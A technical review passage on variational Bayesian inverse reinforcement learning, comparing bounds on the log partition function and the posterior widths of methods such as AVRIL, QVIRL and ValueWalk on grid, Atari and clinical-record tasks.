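A lower bound would be safe if log Z had a plus sign in the ELBO, but it has a minus sign. Write F(θ, π) for the bound. Putting it in place of log Z gives a new objective,

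J(q, π) = β Σₖ E_q[R(τₖ, θ)] − K E_q[F(θ, π)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

= ELBO(q) + K E_q[KL(π ‖ p(· | θ))]

J is never smaller than the ELBO and can exceed the log evidence, so a high value no longer means that q is close to the posterior. In the one-feature example with a uniform π, the q that maximises J reaches −2.43, far above the log evidence of −6.16, but is centred at 3 instead of 0.94.

Fitting is now a max-min problem, maximising J over q and minimising it over π. If π is not close to its optimum, moving q towards rewards that π fits badly can raise J. At θ = 3, the demonstrator would choose the feature 95% of the time, but the uniform policy chooses it only half the time. The uniform policy's bound on the log partition function is 0.86 too low at θ = 3, compared with 0.10 too low at θ = 0.9. Over ten demonstrations, the difference between these errors multiplies the odds of θ = 3 against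 θ = 0.9 by nearly 2,000.

The same thing happens when the policy misses some good trajectories. Suppose π never picks C in the four-trajectory example but is otherwise as good as possible. The bound is then 1.50 too low under θ₂ and 0.58 too low under θ₁, so each demonstration wrongly adds 0.91 to the log odds of θ₂. Finn and colleagues mention this risk for energy-based models, a broader class with the same exponential form in which low energy corresponds to high reward. They say training may mistakenly give low energy to regions that approximate inference cannot find.

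The problem also appears in practice. In *Exploring bidirectional bounds for minimax-training of Energy-based models*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an energy-based model on toy data with the equivalent of J, and the energy of the training data drifted towards minus infinity. In another test, they fixed the energy at its correct value and trained only the generator, which corresponds to the policy. The generator still collapsed onto part of the data, and its divergence from the target stayed well above zero. The bound can therefore be loose even when the reward is correct. In a Bayesian fit, a Gaussian prior keeps the weights finite but does not remove the bias. The one-feature example has such a prior and still ends up at 3.

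### Bounding log Z from above

An *upper* bound on log Z restores the guarantee, because the objective is then never greater than the ELBO. Kuleshov and Ermon derive one from importance weights:

log Z(θ) ≤ ½ log E_π[ (exp(β R(τ, θ)) / π(τ))² ]

The average weight is Z(θ), and the average of a square is at least the square of the average. The two sides are equal when π is the maximum-entropy model.

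With this bound, a poor policy causes the opposite error, because the bound penalizes rewards that the policy fits badly. In the one-feature example with a uniform policy, the approximate posterior peaks at 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.46. It is overconfident and is pulled towards zero, where the uniform policy is exactly right. These errors are much smaller than those of the lower bound with the same policy, though that may not be true in other problems.

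The guarantee applies to the exact average over π, but an analyst usually has only a sample. For θ₂ in the four-trajectory example, the exact bound from a uniform policy is 4.71, which is above the true 4.25. If the sample contains A, B and D once each, the estimated bound is 3.19, which is below the true value and so overstates the likelihood of θ₂, as the lower bound did. Kuleshov and Ermon warn that samples tend to underestimate the partition function when π starts far from the model, and that their method does not apply directly to sharply peaked models with several modes. They suggest starting from a nearly uniform model and letting π follow as the model changes. For rewards, this could mean starting with small weights or a small β. On a 5 × 5 grid of magnetic spins, their estimate of log Z tracked the exact value after about ten updates, but they were fitting a single set of parameters,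 so π had to follow only one changing model.

Senetaire, Jeha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Energy-Based Models by Self-normalising the Likelihood*, use a different upper bound, which holds for any number b:

log Z(θ) ≤ b + e^(−b) Z(θ) − 1

The two sides are equal when b = log Z(θ). The right-hand side is linear in Z(θ), so an unbiased estimate of Z(θ), even from a single trajectory, gives an unbiased estimate of the bound. This avoids the bias from taking the logarithm of a noisy average.

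For a single θ, b is one extra number to learn. A posterior needs a different b for each θ, so b has to be a function of θ. Senetaire and colleagues trained a network b(x) alongside the model for regression, where every input x has its own normalising constant. Replacing x with θ would give a network b(θ) for reward inference.

This bound also stays close to log Z when b has moderate errors. If b(θ) is wrong by 0.1, the bound is only about 0.005 too high. With 50 demonstrations, using b(θ) directly as log Z would cause an error of 5 in the log posterior, while using the bound would cause an error of about 0.26. Z must still be estimated, which can take a very large number of samples when good trajectories are rare.

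Together, this bound and the ordinary importance-sampling estimate bracket the log-likelihood, on average over samples. On one of Senetaire and colleagues' low-dimensional test datasets, the two averages were −1.83 and −1.81 per observation. This gap of 0.02 is small for judging a fitted model, but over 50 demonstrations it adds up to 1 in the log posterior.

*A new class of upper bounds on the log partition function* (Wainwright, Jaakkola and Willsky, 2013) gives upper bounds that need no sampling. It combines simpler distributions whose variable dependencies form a tree, which makes the sums easy. Finding the best such bound is a convex problem with a single minimum. The method might suit tasks whose state consists of many on/off variables, where a backward pass is impractical. An unsampled trajectory cannot invalidate the bound, but the bound can be loose.

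Geng and colleagues train the energy on an upper bound and the generator on a lower bound. Their upper bound adds a penalty to J when the slopes of the energy and of the generator's log density do not match. The penalty prevented the divergence in their toy run. It includes a constant that they drop during training. Because this constant depends on how steep the energy function is relative to the generator, dropping it could distort a posterior over rewards, even if it does little harm when fitting one model.

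### How the curvature of log Z sets the width

A posterior also needs the right width. For a linear reward, the demonstrations' total reward is a straight line in θ. It shifts the posterior but does not narrow it, so all the narrowing that the data produce comes from the curvature of log Z. The second derivative of log Z is β² times the covariance of the features, and the Gaussian q that maximises the ELBO therefore satisfies

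(covariance of q)⁻¹ = (covariance of prior)⁻¹ + K β² E_q[Cov_θ(Φ)]

where Cov_θ(Φ) is the covariance of the features when the demonstrator's weights are θ. Demonstrations say most about a weight when the demonstrator's choices on that feature could easily have gone either way. If nearly every plausible θ leads to the same choice, watching that choice again adds little.

In the one-feature example, the model assigns the feature probability 0.71 at θ = 0.90, so the feature's variance is 0.71 × 0.29, or 0.206. Ten demonstrations and the prior give a total curvature of 3.06, so the standard deviation is 1/√3.06 = 0.57. This is a Laplace approximation applied to θ instead of to trajectories. The table shows how the posterior changes when something else replaces log Z.

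| Replacement for log Z | Mode | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None needed (exact) | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Nothing (Z ignored) | 8 | 1 |
| Average reward | 3 | 1 |
| Maximum reward | 0 | 0.37 |
| Lower bound from one trained policy for all θ | 0.90 | 1 |
| Upper bound from a uniform policy | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Ignoring Z and using the average reward both replace log Z with a straight line, so the posterior standard deviation stays at the prior's value of 1 however many demonstrations there are. The maximum reward is zero for negative θ and θ for positive θ, so it has a kink at zero and no curvature elsewhere. For this approximation, the standard deviation in the table therefore comes from integrating the posterior directly instead of from the Laplace approximation.

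Training one policy for all θ finds the correct mode of the posterior but misestimates its width. With π fixed, F(θ, π) is linear in θ, so the policy again contributes no curvature, and the reported uncertainty would be the same after ten demonstrations as after ten thousand. The mode is correct because the policy that minimises J is the maximum-entropy policy for the mean of q, so checking only the learned reward would not reveal the error.

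The remedy is to condition the policy on θ, for example with a network that takes the reward parameters as an extra input. The policy's expected features then change with θ, which provides the missing curvature. In the example, a policy that chooses the feature with probability e^θ/(1 + e^θ) gives log Z exactly. But conditioning is not enough if the policy has the wrong amount of randomness. The maximum-reward approximation also adapts to θ, by using the best trajectory for each value, but it leaves out the entropy. The resulting error is largest at θ = 0, where the demonstrator's choice is most random, so the posterior peaks there.

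A conditioned policy also takes more training, because it must be nearly optimal for any reward q might move to. If it is good only for rewards near the current q, an optimiser that relies on the lower bound can still move q to rewards where the policy is poor.

The choice of q also limits the width. A common simplification gives each weight an independent Gaussian, which ignores correlations between weights. If two weights have a posterior correlation of −0.9, perhaps because minutes and turns usually rise together, q's standard deviations for them are only 44% as large as the true ones, even if log Z is exact.

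### A training loop without values of Z

The optimiser can avoid evaluating log Z altogether. As Ingraham and Marks (2016), in *Variational Inference for Sparse and Undirected Models*, point out, it needs only the gradient of log Z, which is β times the expected features, and simulated data can estimate those. They developed their method for undirected graphical models, whose probabilities have the same exponential form as the trajectory model with a linear reward. Suppose q is a Gaussian with a mean μ and standard deviation s for each weight, and the prior is standard normal. Adapted to trajectories, each round of training has four steps:

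1. Draw ε from a standard normal distribution and set θ = μ + sε.
2. Simulate trajectories from the maximum-entropy model with reward parameters θ, and average their features to get Φ̂.
3. Compute the gradient of the log posterior, g = βK(Φ̄ − Φ̂) − θ, where Φ̄ is the average of the demonstrations' features.
4. Add a small multiple of g to μ, and a small multiple of gsε + 1 to log s.

The 1 in the last step comes from the entropy of q and always widens q. The product gsε usually narrows q, because a larger θ produces more of the feature in the simulations, which lowers g. In the one-feature example, the two effects balance at the best Gaussian, which has a mean of 0.94 and a standard deviation of 0.58.

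This balance depends on simulating from the θ drawn in step 1. If an implementation saves time by using a policy trained for μ, it repeats the shared-policy error, so Φ̂ does not respond to ε and s settles at the prior's value of 1. Ingraham and Marks shorten the simulation by keeping a set of Markov chains running from one round to the next, so that each round needs only a few updates. But a chain that adjusts slowly to each new θ would weaken the response of Φ̂ to ε and leave q too wide.

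Another gradient formula based on random draws of θ is the score-function estimator, which multiplies the log-likelihood by the gradient of log q. Ingraham and Marks reject it because it needs log Z itself and has extremely high variance. A smaller drawback of their own method is that it cannot report the ELBO without values of log Z, so comparing two priors or two families of q still requires one of the bounds above. The method also still depends on the simulator producing the relevant trajectories. If it never produces C, the expected features are wrong, and the loop converges smoothly to the wrong posterior.

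In simulations of magnetic systems, Ingraham and Marks's method recovered the interactions between spins with lower error than several standard methods that produce a single estimate. They combined their method with a prior that favours sparse solutions, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the variational part. They also measured the accuracy of the estimates but not the width of q.

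Sparse priors would be useful in IRL when an analyst lists many features and expects most to be irrelevant. They often give each weight its own unknown scale, and a small scale keeps the weight near zero. The weight and its scale therefore depend strongly on each other, and a q that treats them as independent tends to miss the region where both are small. Ingraham and Marks solve this by fitting q over the scale and the weight divided by its scale, which are independent under the prior.

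The approximation does not have to be Gaussian. *A Stein Gradient Descent Approach for Doubly Intractable Distributions* (2024) adapts a method that moves a set of parameter values together until they are spread out like the posterior. The original method needs the exact gradient of the log posterior at each value. The partition function makes that gradient intractable, so the adapted version estimates it by simulation. The set can represent a posterior with several peaks, but each value needs its own simulations.

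### Gaussian-process rewards

A linear reward requires the analyst to know how the features combine. A Gaussian process avoids this requirement by putting a prior on functions, under which states with similar features tend to have similar rewards. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), Levine, Popović and Koltun combined this prior with a maximum-entropy likelihood. According to the paper's poster, the method learns rewards u at a small number of points in feature space, called inducing points, and fills in the rest from the Gaussian process. It produces a single best value of u rather than a posterior.

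Dilkas (2019), in *Variational Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, replaces the best value with a Gaussian distribution q(u). Given u, the rewards of all other states follow the prior's own formula, so the only unknowns in q are the mean and covariance of u, along with the settings that control how similarity between states is measured. The ELBO has three parts: the expected reward of the demonstrated states, the KL divergence from q(u) to the prior, and an expected sum of soft values,

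E_q[ Σ ( V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] ) ]

which the ELBO subtracts. The sum covers every step of every demonstration, and s′ is the next state. With deterministic transitions and no discounting, neighbouring terms cancel along each demonstration, leaving the soft value at the start minus the soft value at the end. This is the role that log Z plays in the trajectory model.

Soft values appear here with both signs, so a lower or upper bound on V alone would not bound the ELBO. Dilkas instead computes V by soft value iteration for each reward drawn from q, which is feasible only for small problems. Dilkas's main theorem is that the derivative of the averaged soft value equals the average of the derivatives, whenever the derivative exists. The optimiser can therefore draw rewards from q, differentiate the soft value at each one and average the results.

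The experiments are tiny, with three states and two single-step demonstrations in one and ten states in another. Dilkas concludes that the covariances can distinguish clear data from noisy data but do not reflect the amount of data. That would be a serious limitation, because a posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates. The ELBO is probably not the cause, since its curvature grows with K. Normalisation may explain the result. The plots for the three-state problem vary the number of copies of each demonstration from one to three, but they show normalised covariances, which can hide changes in overall width.

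Damianou, Abbeel and Spanos (2015) had already used variational inference with a more flexible prior, which stacks several layers of Gaussian processes to learn complicated rewards from few demonstrations. The maximum-entropy likelihood made the usual inference methods for such models intractable, so they developed a variational approximation for this case.

### Variational methods with a different target

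Several IRL methods have "variational" in their name or derivation but do not approximate a posterior over θ. Their outputs can look similar, so it is important to check which unknown the variational distribution describes.

Gui and Doshi (2023), in *A Novel Variational Lower Bound For Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduce a binary variable for each step that records whether the action was optimal. A classifier takes the state and action and estimates the probability that the action was optimal. It is trained to tell the expert's steps from the learner's. A reward network gives a second estimate, based on the reward plus the change in discounted value from one state to the next. The reward network is trained to reduce the KL divergence between the two estimates. The fitted distribution therefore describes whether actions are optimal, and the method, VLB-IRL, returns a single reward function.

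VLB-IRL allows the reward at each step to have a variance, but this variance does not measure uncertainty about what the expert wants. Gui and Doshi prove that the error of an approximation in their method is at most proportional to the variance, and they add a variance term to the objective to control it. They compare the true reward earned by the learned policies on simulated control tasks and report better results than existing methods. For each random seed, they kept the model with the highest return during training, which requires access to the true reward. The method does not produce a reward posterior, so these scores are not evidence of a posterior's accuracy.

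In *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards*, Freymuth, Becker and Neumann use variational inference to train a policy that can do a task in several distinct ways. Their method also returns a single reward, built by summing a series of classifiers. In a path-planning test, new policies trained on this reward found good paths that the original policy had never found, while those trained on an adversarial baseline's reward mostly returned to the paths seen in training. A policy that covers only some of the good trajectories can therefore limit a learned reward even when the goal is a single reward rather than a posterior.

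*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) comes closest to fitting a reward posterior. Its method fits a distribution q(r | s, a) by maximising an ELBO with the usual two terms, an expected log-likelihood and a KL divergence to a prior. But it treats the reward itself as random, so the same action in the same state can yield different rewards, and the spread of q is meant to match that variation. If the reward really varies, its distribution should stay wide even after a thousand demonstrations, whereas a posterior over fixed parameters should narrow.

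In one of their tests, a cautious agent in a 5 × 5 grid could go to a goal with a reliable reward or to one whose reward was drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. It chose the reliable goal in nine out of ten demonstrations. Their method found both goals and identified which one had the variable reward, while a Bayesian IRL baseline did not recover the variance. The result is fair for their purpose, but it does not show a fault in the baseline, because a posterior describes the analyst's uncertainty about the reward and is not meant to describe variation in the reward itself.

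Wu and colleagues also use a different likelihood, proportional to exp(−L), where L measures how far the expert's distribution of total rewards falls short of being at least as good as the current policy's at every level. They drop the normalising constant because, they say, it does not depend on the reward. For a true likelihood this would need a proof, because the constant is a sum over all the demonstrations that could have occurred, and L changes with the reward for each of them. The comparison with the current policy partly replaces Z(θ), since it prevents a reward function from increasing its likelihood just by rating everything highly. Without the constant, though, the width of q depends partly on the scale of L, so it is safer to treat q as a fitted model of variable rewards than as a calibrated measure of belief. The method does fairly well as such a model. On recordings of freely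 moving mice, the average rewards it inferred had a correlation of about 0.3 with measured dopamine levels.

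## Variational posteriors built on Q-values: AVRIL and QVIRL

AVRIL and QVIRL are variational methods that avoid the partition function over trajectories by using the action-level likelihood of Ramachandran and Amir. Their difficulty is that this likelihood depends on optimal Q-values, while the prior and the posterior describe rewards, so optimisation requires an accurate and computationally efficient way to link the two.

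### One Bellman step instead of planning

Computing optimal Q-values from a reward takes planning, because each Q-value depends on everything the agent might do later. Going from Q-values to the reward takes one step:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

Suppose an action has a Q-value of 7.5 and leads to a state whose two actions have Q-values of 8 and 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for the action is 7.5 − 0.9 × 8 = 0.3. Every reward function in a discounted task has exactly one optimal Q-function, and every Q-function is optimal for exactly one reward function, so a method can search over Q-values without excluding any reward.

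ValueWalk, the MCMC sampler introduced in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, works this way. At each step it evaluates the likelihood at a proposed set of Q-values and the prior at the rewards they imply. Both are differentiable, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient of the posterior to propose values that are far from the current ones but still probable. On small grids its samples did not differ significantly from PolicyWalk's, and it produced them much faster. The table gives the seconds needed per effective sample.

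| Method | Grid with 9 states | Grid with 36 states | Grid with 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Searching over Q-values requires a correction, because equal volumes of Q-values do not correspond to equal volumes of rewards. The prior density of Q is the prior density of the reward multiplied by the determinant of I − γP, where P gives the probability of moving from each state-action pair to the next under the policy that is optimal for Q. The paper reports that leaving out the determinant made no significant difference to the samples, but this does not hold for every task. In a task with one state, where the agent can either stay or leave for good, the determinant at γ = 0.9 is 0.1 if staying is better and 1 if leaving is better. Without the determinant, the sampler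 would overstate the odds that staying is better by a factor of ten.

ValueWalk also handles continuous states by sampling the parameters of a function that computes Q-values. On three simulated control tasks, it took 2 to 19 hours, whereas AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes.

### AVRIL

In *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chan and van der Schaar (2021) wanted to use hospital records to infer what doctors value. Researchers can't let a learning algorithm experiment on patients, so their method, approximate variational reward imitation learning (AVRIL), uses only the demonstrations, without a simulator or known transition probabilities.

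An ordinary ELBO would need the average log-likelihood over rewards drawn from q. For each draw, the optimiser would have to plan to find the Q-values, and then differentiate through the planning. AVRIL avoids this with two neural networks that train together. The reward encoder takes a state, or a state and an action, and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over the reward there. The Q-network outputs a single Q-value for each action. At each demonstrated step, the Q-network implies a reward of Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the demonstrator's next action. Chan and van der Schaar require this implied reward to be reasonably probable under the encoder's Gaussian, and they turn the requirement into a penalty with weight λ. The full objective is a sum over the demonstrated steps of

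log[ exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b)) ] − KL( q(R(s, a)) ‖ p(R(s, a)) ) + λ log q( Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′) )

The likelihood term trains the Q-network to predict the demonstrator's actions. Alone, it would be behavioural cloning, which copies actions without inferring a reward. The KL term keeps the encoder close to the prior, and the λ term couples the two networks. The derivation starts from an ELBO, but the final objective is not one because the likelihood does not depend on a reward drawn from q.

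The 2021 tests mostly measured how well AVRIL imitates demonstrators. On MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, AVRIL and the baselines predicted doctors' daily decisions about ventilators alone, or about ventilators and antibiotics together. AVRIL had the highest accuracy and average precision in both versions, but the other methods were close behind. On the ventilator-only task, its area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking) was 0.917, and the baselines scored between 0.905 and 0.920. The learned reward for ventilating an otherwise average patient rose as the patient's blood oxygen fell below average, as one would hope. On simulated tasks such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, AVRIL matched the demonstrator with at most 15 demonstrations, though some methods designed only for imitation needed fewer.

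Chan and van der Schaar show a small grid in which the reward's posterior standard deviation is high in states the demonstrator seldom visited. This pattern is right, but it is weak evidence that the posterior's uncertainty estimates are correct, because AVRIL updates the reward only at demonstrated states. Other states stay uncertain whatever the demonstrations imply about them.

### Why AVRIL's posterior has the wrong width

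Many different Q-functions can explain a few demonstrations, and each implies a different reward. A true posterior over rewards includes all of these rewards. AVRIL has only one Q-function, which implies one reward at each step, and the λ term pulls the encoder's distribution towards that reward. Chan and van der Schaar call the joint optimisation "theoretically suspect" because a single Q-function cannot reflect a whole distribution over rewards.

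The width of AVRIL's posterior therefore comes largely from λ. Consider one reward with prior variance σ₀², and suppose the Q-network's implied reward equals the prior mean. The parts of the objective that depend on the encoder's variance v are

−v/(2σ₀²) + ½ log v − (λ/2) log v

and the maximum is at v = (1 − λ)σ₀². As λ approaches 0 the posterior returns to the prior, and as λ approaches 1 it collapses to a point. If the implied reward differs from the prior mean, the variance is somewhat larger, but the number of demonstrations still has no direct effect. Duplicating every demonstration multiplies the whole objective by two, which leaves the best encoder and Q-network exactly as they were. A real posterior would become narrower.

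Bajgar and colleagues observed both extremes on a 3 × 3 grid. For a fair comparison, they gave AVRIL the transition probabilities and applied its KL and λ terms to every state and action. This changes how many times each term is counted, so the collapse need not occur at λ = 1. At λ = 0.1, the posterior was essentially the prior. At λ = 0.2, its standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where MCMC gave values between 40 and 64. At λ = 0.5, it fell below 0.001 in eight states. The 2021 paper gives no rule for choosing λ. An analyst could tune λ to match MCMC results, but only on problems small enough for MCMC, where AVRIL is unnecessary.

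### QVIRL's distribution over Q-values

Q-based variational IRL (QVIRL), which Bajgar and colleagues published in August 2026, puts the variational distribution on the Q-values and derives the reward distribution from it. For each state and action, a neural network outputs the mean and standard deviation of the Q-value, and a short vector called an embedding. Any set of Q-values has a joint Gaussian distribution, in which two Q-values are strongly correlated if their embeddings are close together.

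The correlations are essential because demonstrations constrain the differences between Q-values much more than their level. Adding 100 to every Q-value in a state leaves the demonstrator's choice probabilities unchanged. Suppose two actions have Q-values with a standard deviation of 10 each. If their correlation is 0.99, the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 1.4, compared with 14 if they were independent. QVIRL's posterior can therefore show fairly clearly which action is better while leaving the value of each uncertain.

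Correlations also matter for the reward. When an action leads to a single next state with value V′, the reward is Q − γV′, and its variance is

σ_Q² − 2γ Cov(Q, V′) + γ²σ_V²

If Q and V′ each have a standard deviation of 10 and γ = 0.9, the reward's standard deviation is 3.2 when their correlation is 0.95 and 13.5 when they are independent.

The value V′ is the maximum of several Q-values, and the maximum of Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. QVIRL uses an approximation that Charles Clark published in 1961. For two Gaussian variables with means μ₁ and μ₂, the exact mean of the maximum is

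μ₁Φ(ν) + μ₂Φ(−ν) + ωφ(ν), with ν = (μ₁ − μ₂)/ω

where ω is the standard deviation of their difference, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. A similar formula gives the variance. With more than two actions, the method takes the maximum of the first two, treats the result as Gaussian, compares it with the third, and so on. For three independent standard normal variables this gives a mean of 0.848, very close to the exact 0.846.

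Bajgar and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, which sets the distribution of V′ to that of the Q-value with the highest mean. If two actions have independent standard normal Q-values, the rule gives V′ a mean of 0, whereas the correct mean is 0.56. At γ = 0.9, the inferred reward would then be too high by 0.51. The rule causes no such error where one action is clearly best. Bajgar and colleagues found that it works well in most cases and suggest starting with it in a new implementation.

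With Clark's approximation, every reward is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian too, with a known mean and variance. The true posterior can be skewed, as it was towards negative values for several rewards in the 3 × 3 grid. The Gaussian could not reproduce this skew, but its means and variances roughly matched those from MCMC.

### Averaging the likelihood over Q-values

QVIRL also needs the probability of each demonstrated action, averaged over the uncertain Q-values. This average has no exact formula, so Bajgar and colleagues use an existing approximation:

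p(a | s) ≈ 1 / Σ_b exp( −β(μ_a − μ_b) / √(1 + 3β²ω_ab²/π²) )

Here μ_a is the mean Q-value of action a, and ω_ab is the standard deviation of the difference between the Q-values of a and b. Uncertainty shrinks the gap between the means, which moves the prediction towards an even split. If β = 2 and one of two actions has a mean Q-value 1 higher than the other, the probability of that action is 0.88 when the Q-values are certain. If both Q-values have a standard deviation of 10, as in the example above, the probability is 0.75 with a correlation of 0.99 and 0.53 with no correlation. The approximation was reasonably accurate when compared with averages over 10,000 random draws, though less so at low correlations.

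The loss that QVIRL minimises is

−Σ log p(a | s) + KL( q(R) ‖ p(R) )

QVIRL's loss resembles a negative ELBO, except that it uses the logarithm of the average likelihood instead of the average log-likelihood. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so the negated loss can exceed the log evidence and is not a lower bound on it. Bajgar and colleagues call the objective "ELBO-like".

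QVIRL's loss in effect gives each demonstrated action its own draw of the Q-values, whereas a real demonstrator has one set of Q-values throughout, so the posterior can stay wide however many demonstrations there are. Suppose a task has a single choice between two actions, whose rewards have independent, identical Gaussian priors, and the demonstrator picks each action 500 times. An exact posterior would be confident that the two rewards are nearly equal. But the prior itself minimises QVIRL's loss, because two actions with equal mean rewards each get a predicted probability of one half, however uncertain those rewards are. If the demonstrator instead picks one action 80% of the time, the standard deviation of the difference between the two rewards stays at 79% of its prior value under QVIRL's loss, even with unlimited data. Fitting a Gaussian by the true ELBO would shrink it towards zero.

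This weakness should matter most where the demonstrator visits the same states many times. One possible remedy is to draw Q-values at random during training and average the log-likelihoods. Bajgar and colleagues tried random draws in preliminary experiments and found that training was very slow and produced worse policies, but they did not tune the method extensively.

### Comparison with MCMC on small grids

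The main test of QVIRL's posterior used 100 random 8 × 8 grids. Each state's reward came from a normal distribution with mean −1 and spread 3, which was also the prior. Moves went astray 10% of the time. The demonstrator, with β = 2, supplied five trajectories of at most five steps. As a reference, ValueWalk drew 5,000 samples from each grid's posterior. AVRIL had an advantage because its λ was chosen to bring its posterior as close as possible to the MCMC posterior on ten other grids.

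| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the MCMC reward posterior | 0 | 0.486 | 1.704 |
| Log density at the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Coverage of 90% intervals for rewards | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Coverage of 90% intervals for action probabilities | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Distance from the MCMC action predictions | 0 | 0.207 | 0.250 |

The first row uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The last row uses total variation distance, which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for completely different ones.

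AVRIL is overconfident here, since its 90% intervals miss almost half of the true rewards. QVIRL's coverage is almost exactly right, but coverage alone is a weak test because the true rewards come from the prior. A method that returned the prior without using the demonstrations would also have a coverage of 0.90. The demonstrations contain at most 25 steps, so they leave most of the 64 states unvisited. If the spread of 3 is a standard deviation, the prior's average log density would be about −2.52, only slightly worse than ValueWalk's.

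The distance from the MCMC posterior is therefore more informative, and QVIRL's is less than a third of AVRIL's. Measuring the prior's distance too would show how much of QVIRL's closeness comes from learning. For action predictions, QVIRL's distance from MCMC is only 17% smaller than AVRIL's. Each state was also visited too few times for the test to show whether QVIRL's posterior narrows properly as demonstrations accumulate.

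### What the posterior is worth for choosing actions

Bajgar and colleagues then used each posterior to choose policies for the same grids. One policy maximised the average return over the posterior, and a more cautious one maximised the conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average return in the worst 10% of cases. In the table, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is that of the best policy for the true reward. The last column shows how every policy performs under the MCMC posterior.

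| Policy | Return under the true reward | Average return in the worst 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, average | 75.4 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 75.8 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, average | 70.8 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 66.9 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, average | −22.2 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, cautious | 36.7 | 14.0 |
| Best for the true reward | 100 | −4.1 |

QVIRL's average policy comes close to ValueWalk's, while AVRIL's does worse than acting at random. QVIRL's cautious policy loses about four points of true return and gains only 0.7 in the worst cases, far less than the standard errors of 2.8 and 3.9. Bajgar and colleagues take the gap between QVIRL and ValueWalk as a sign that QVIRL represents the tails of the posterior less well than its mean. The tails matter because avoiding rare but serious mistakes is one of the main reasons for wanting a posterior. The policy that is best for the true reward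 scores badly in the last column because it passes through states that the demonstrations give little information about.

Caution does change the decision in a simpler example, where one unknown tile lies on a short route to the goal. After one demonstration that fits either a good or a bad tile, crossing it has a Q-value of 8.0 under the mean reward, and going around has 5.2. If the agent plans with each reward set two standard deviations below its mean, the Q-value of crossing drops to 2.7, and the agent goes around.

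A posterior can also guide the choice of which demonstration to request next. On the grids, QVIRL chose the starting states for up to 30 short demonstrations, each time picking the state expected to reveal most about the reward. It learned almost as quickly as ValueWalk. AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests, even though Bajgar and colleagues ran a planner on samples of its rewards to supply the missing uncertainty about Q-values. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, QVIRL did much better when it chose the starting states than when they were random. There was no MCMC reference for this larger task.

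### Larger problems and the limits of QVIRL

As far as its developers know, QVIRL is the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels. They trained it on the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders, with 20 demonstrations of each from a pretrained agent. IQ-Learn, the strongest baseline, learns a single Q-function and no posterior.

| | Pong score | Pong log-likelihood | Space Invaders score | Space Invaders log-likelihood |
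|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | −14.8 | 597 | −18.7 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | −12.4 | 740 | −9.0 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | −8.8 | 658 | −18.6 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | −2.1 | 701 | −5.2 |

QVIRL and IQ-Learn scored within about one standard error of each other, but QVIRL assigned much higher log-likelihood to the demonstrator's actions in held-out games. Part of this advantage comes from averaging over uncertain Q-values, which prevents extremely confident mistakes. Neither measure tests the reward posterior, and nobody has a reference posterior for Atari, so the evidence for calibration comes only from small grids.

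Several parts of QVIRL that are exact on a grid need further approximation in continuous problems. On a grid, QVIRL computes the KL divergence over all states and actions, and Bayes' rule fixes its weight relative to the likelihood. In a continuous problem, QVIRL computes the divergence on a batch of transitions, divides it by the batch size and multiplies it by a new coefficient, also called λ. This coefficient has a different role from AVRIL's λ, but it also affects the width of the posterior because it sets how heavily the prior is weighted relative to the demonstrations. The claim that QVIRL has no hyperparameter of this kind is therefore true only for grids.

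The batch should also contain transitions that the demonstrator did not produce, such as those from a simulator or old records of other agents. Without them, QVIRL trains its posterior only at the states the demonstrator visited, but uncertainty estimates are usually most useful in other states. A hospital that only has records of expert treatment could still run the method, but would have little reason to trust the posterior for unusual patients.

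If the transition probabilities are unknown, QVIRL normally estimates the expected value of the next state from the single next state in the data. This is exact when transitions are deterministic. When they are random, a transition to an unusually good state makes the reward look lower than it is, because the method uses that state's value as the expected value and subtracts too much from the Q-value. Many similar transitions can average out this error.

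The prior also has to be chosen carefully. For Atari, Bajgar and colleagues built it from measures of image similarity, including one for motion, and weighted these measures separately for each game. For Lunar Lander and a motorway driving task, they trained the prior's settings together with the posterior. Fitting the prior to the demonstrations can make the posterior too confident, because the same data are used twice.

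The analyst still has to choose β. Most of the QVIRL experiments used the same β that was used to generate the demonstrations, which is unknown for a real person. When Bajgar and colleagues varied β on small grids, they found that setting it slightly too low, which assumes a less rational demonstrator, was generally safer than setting it too high. With very few demonstrations, a β below the true value even gave the best predictions.

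### Variational reward posteriors for language models

The action-level likelihood suits text generation. The state is the text so far, each action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and transitions are deterministic. A language model already computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so the likelihood's normalising sum needs no extra computation.

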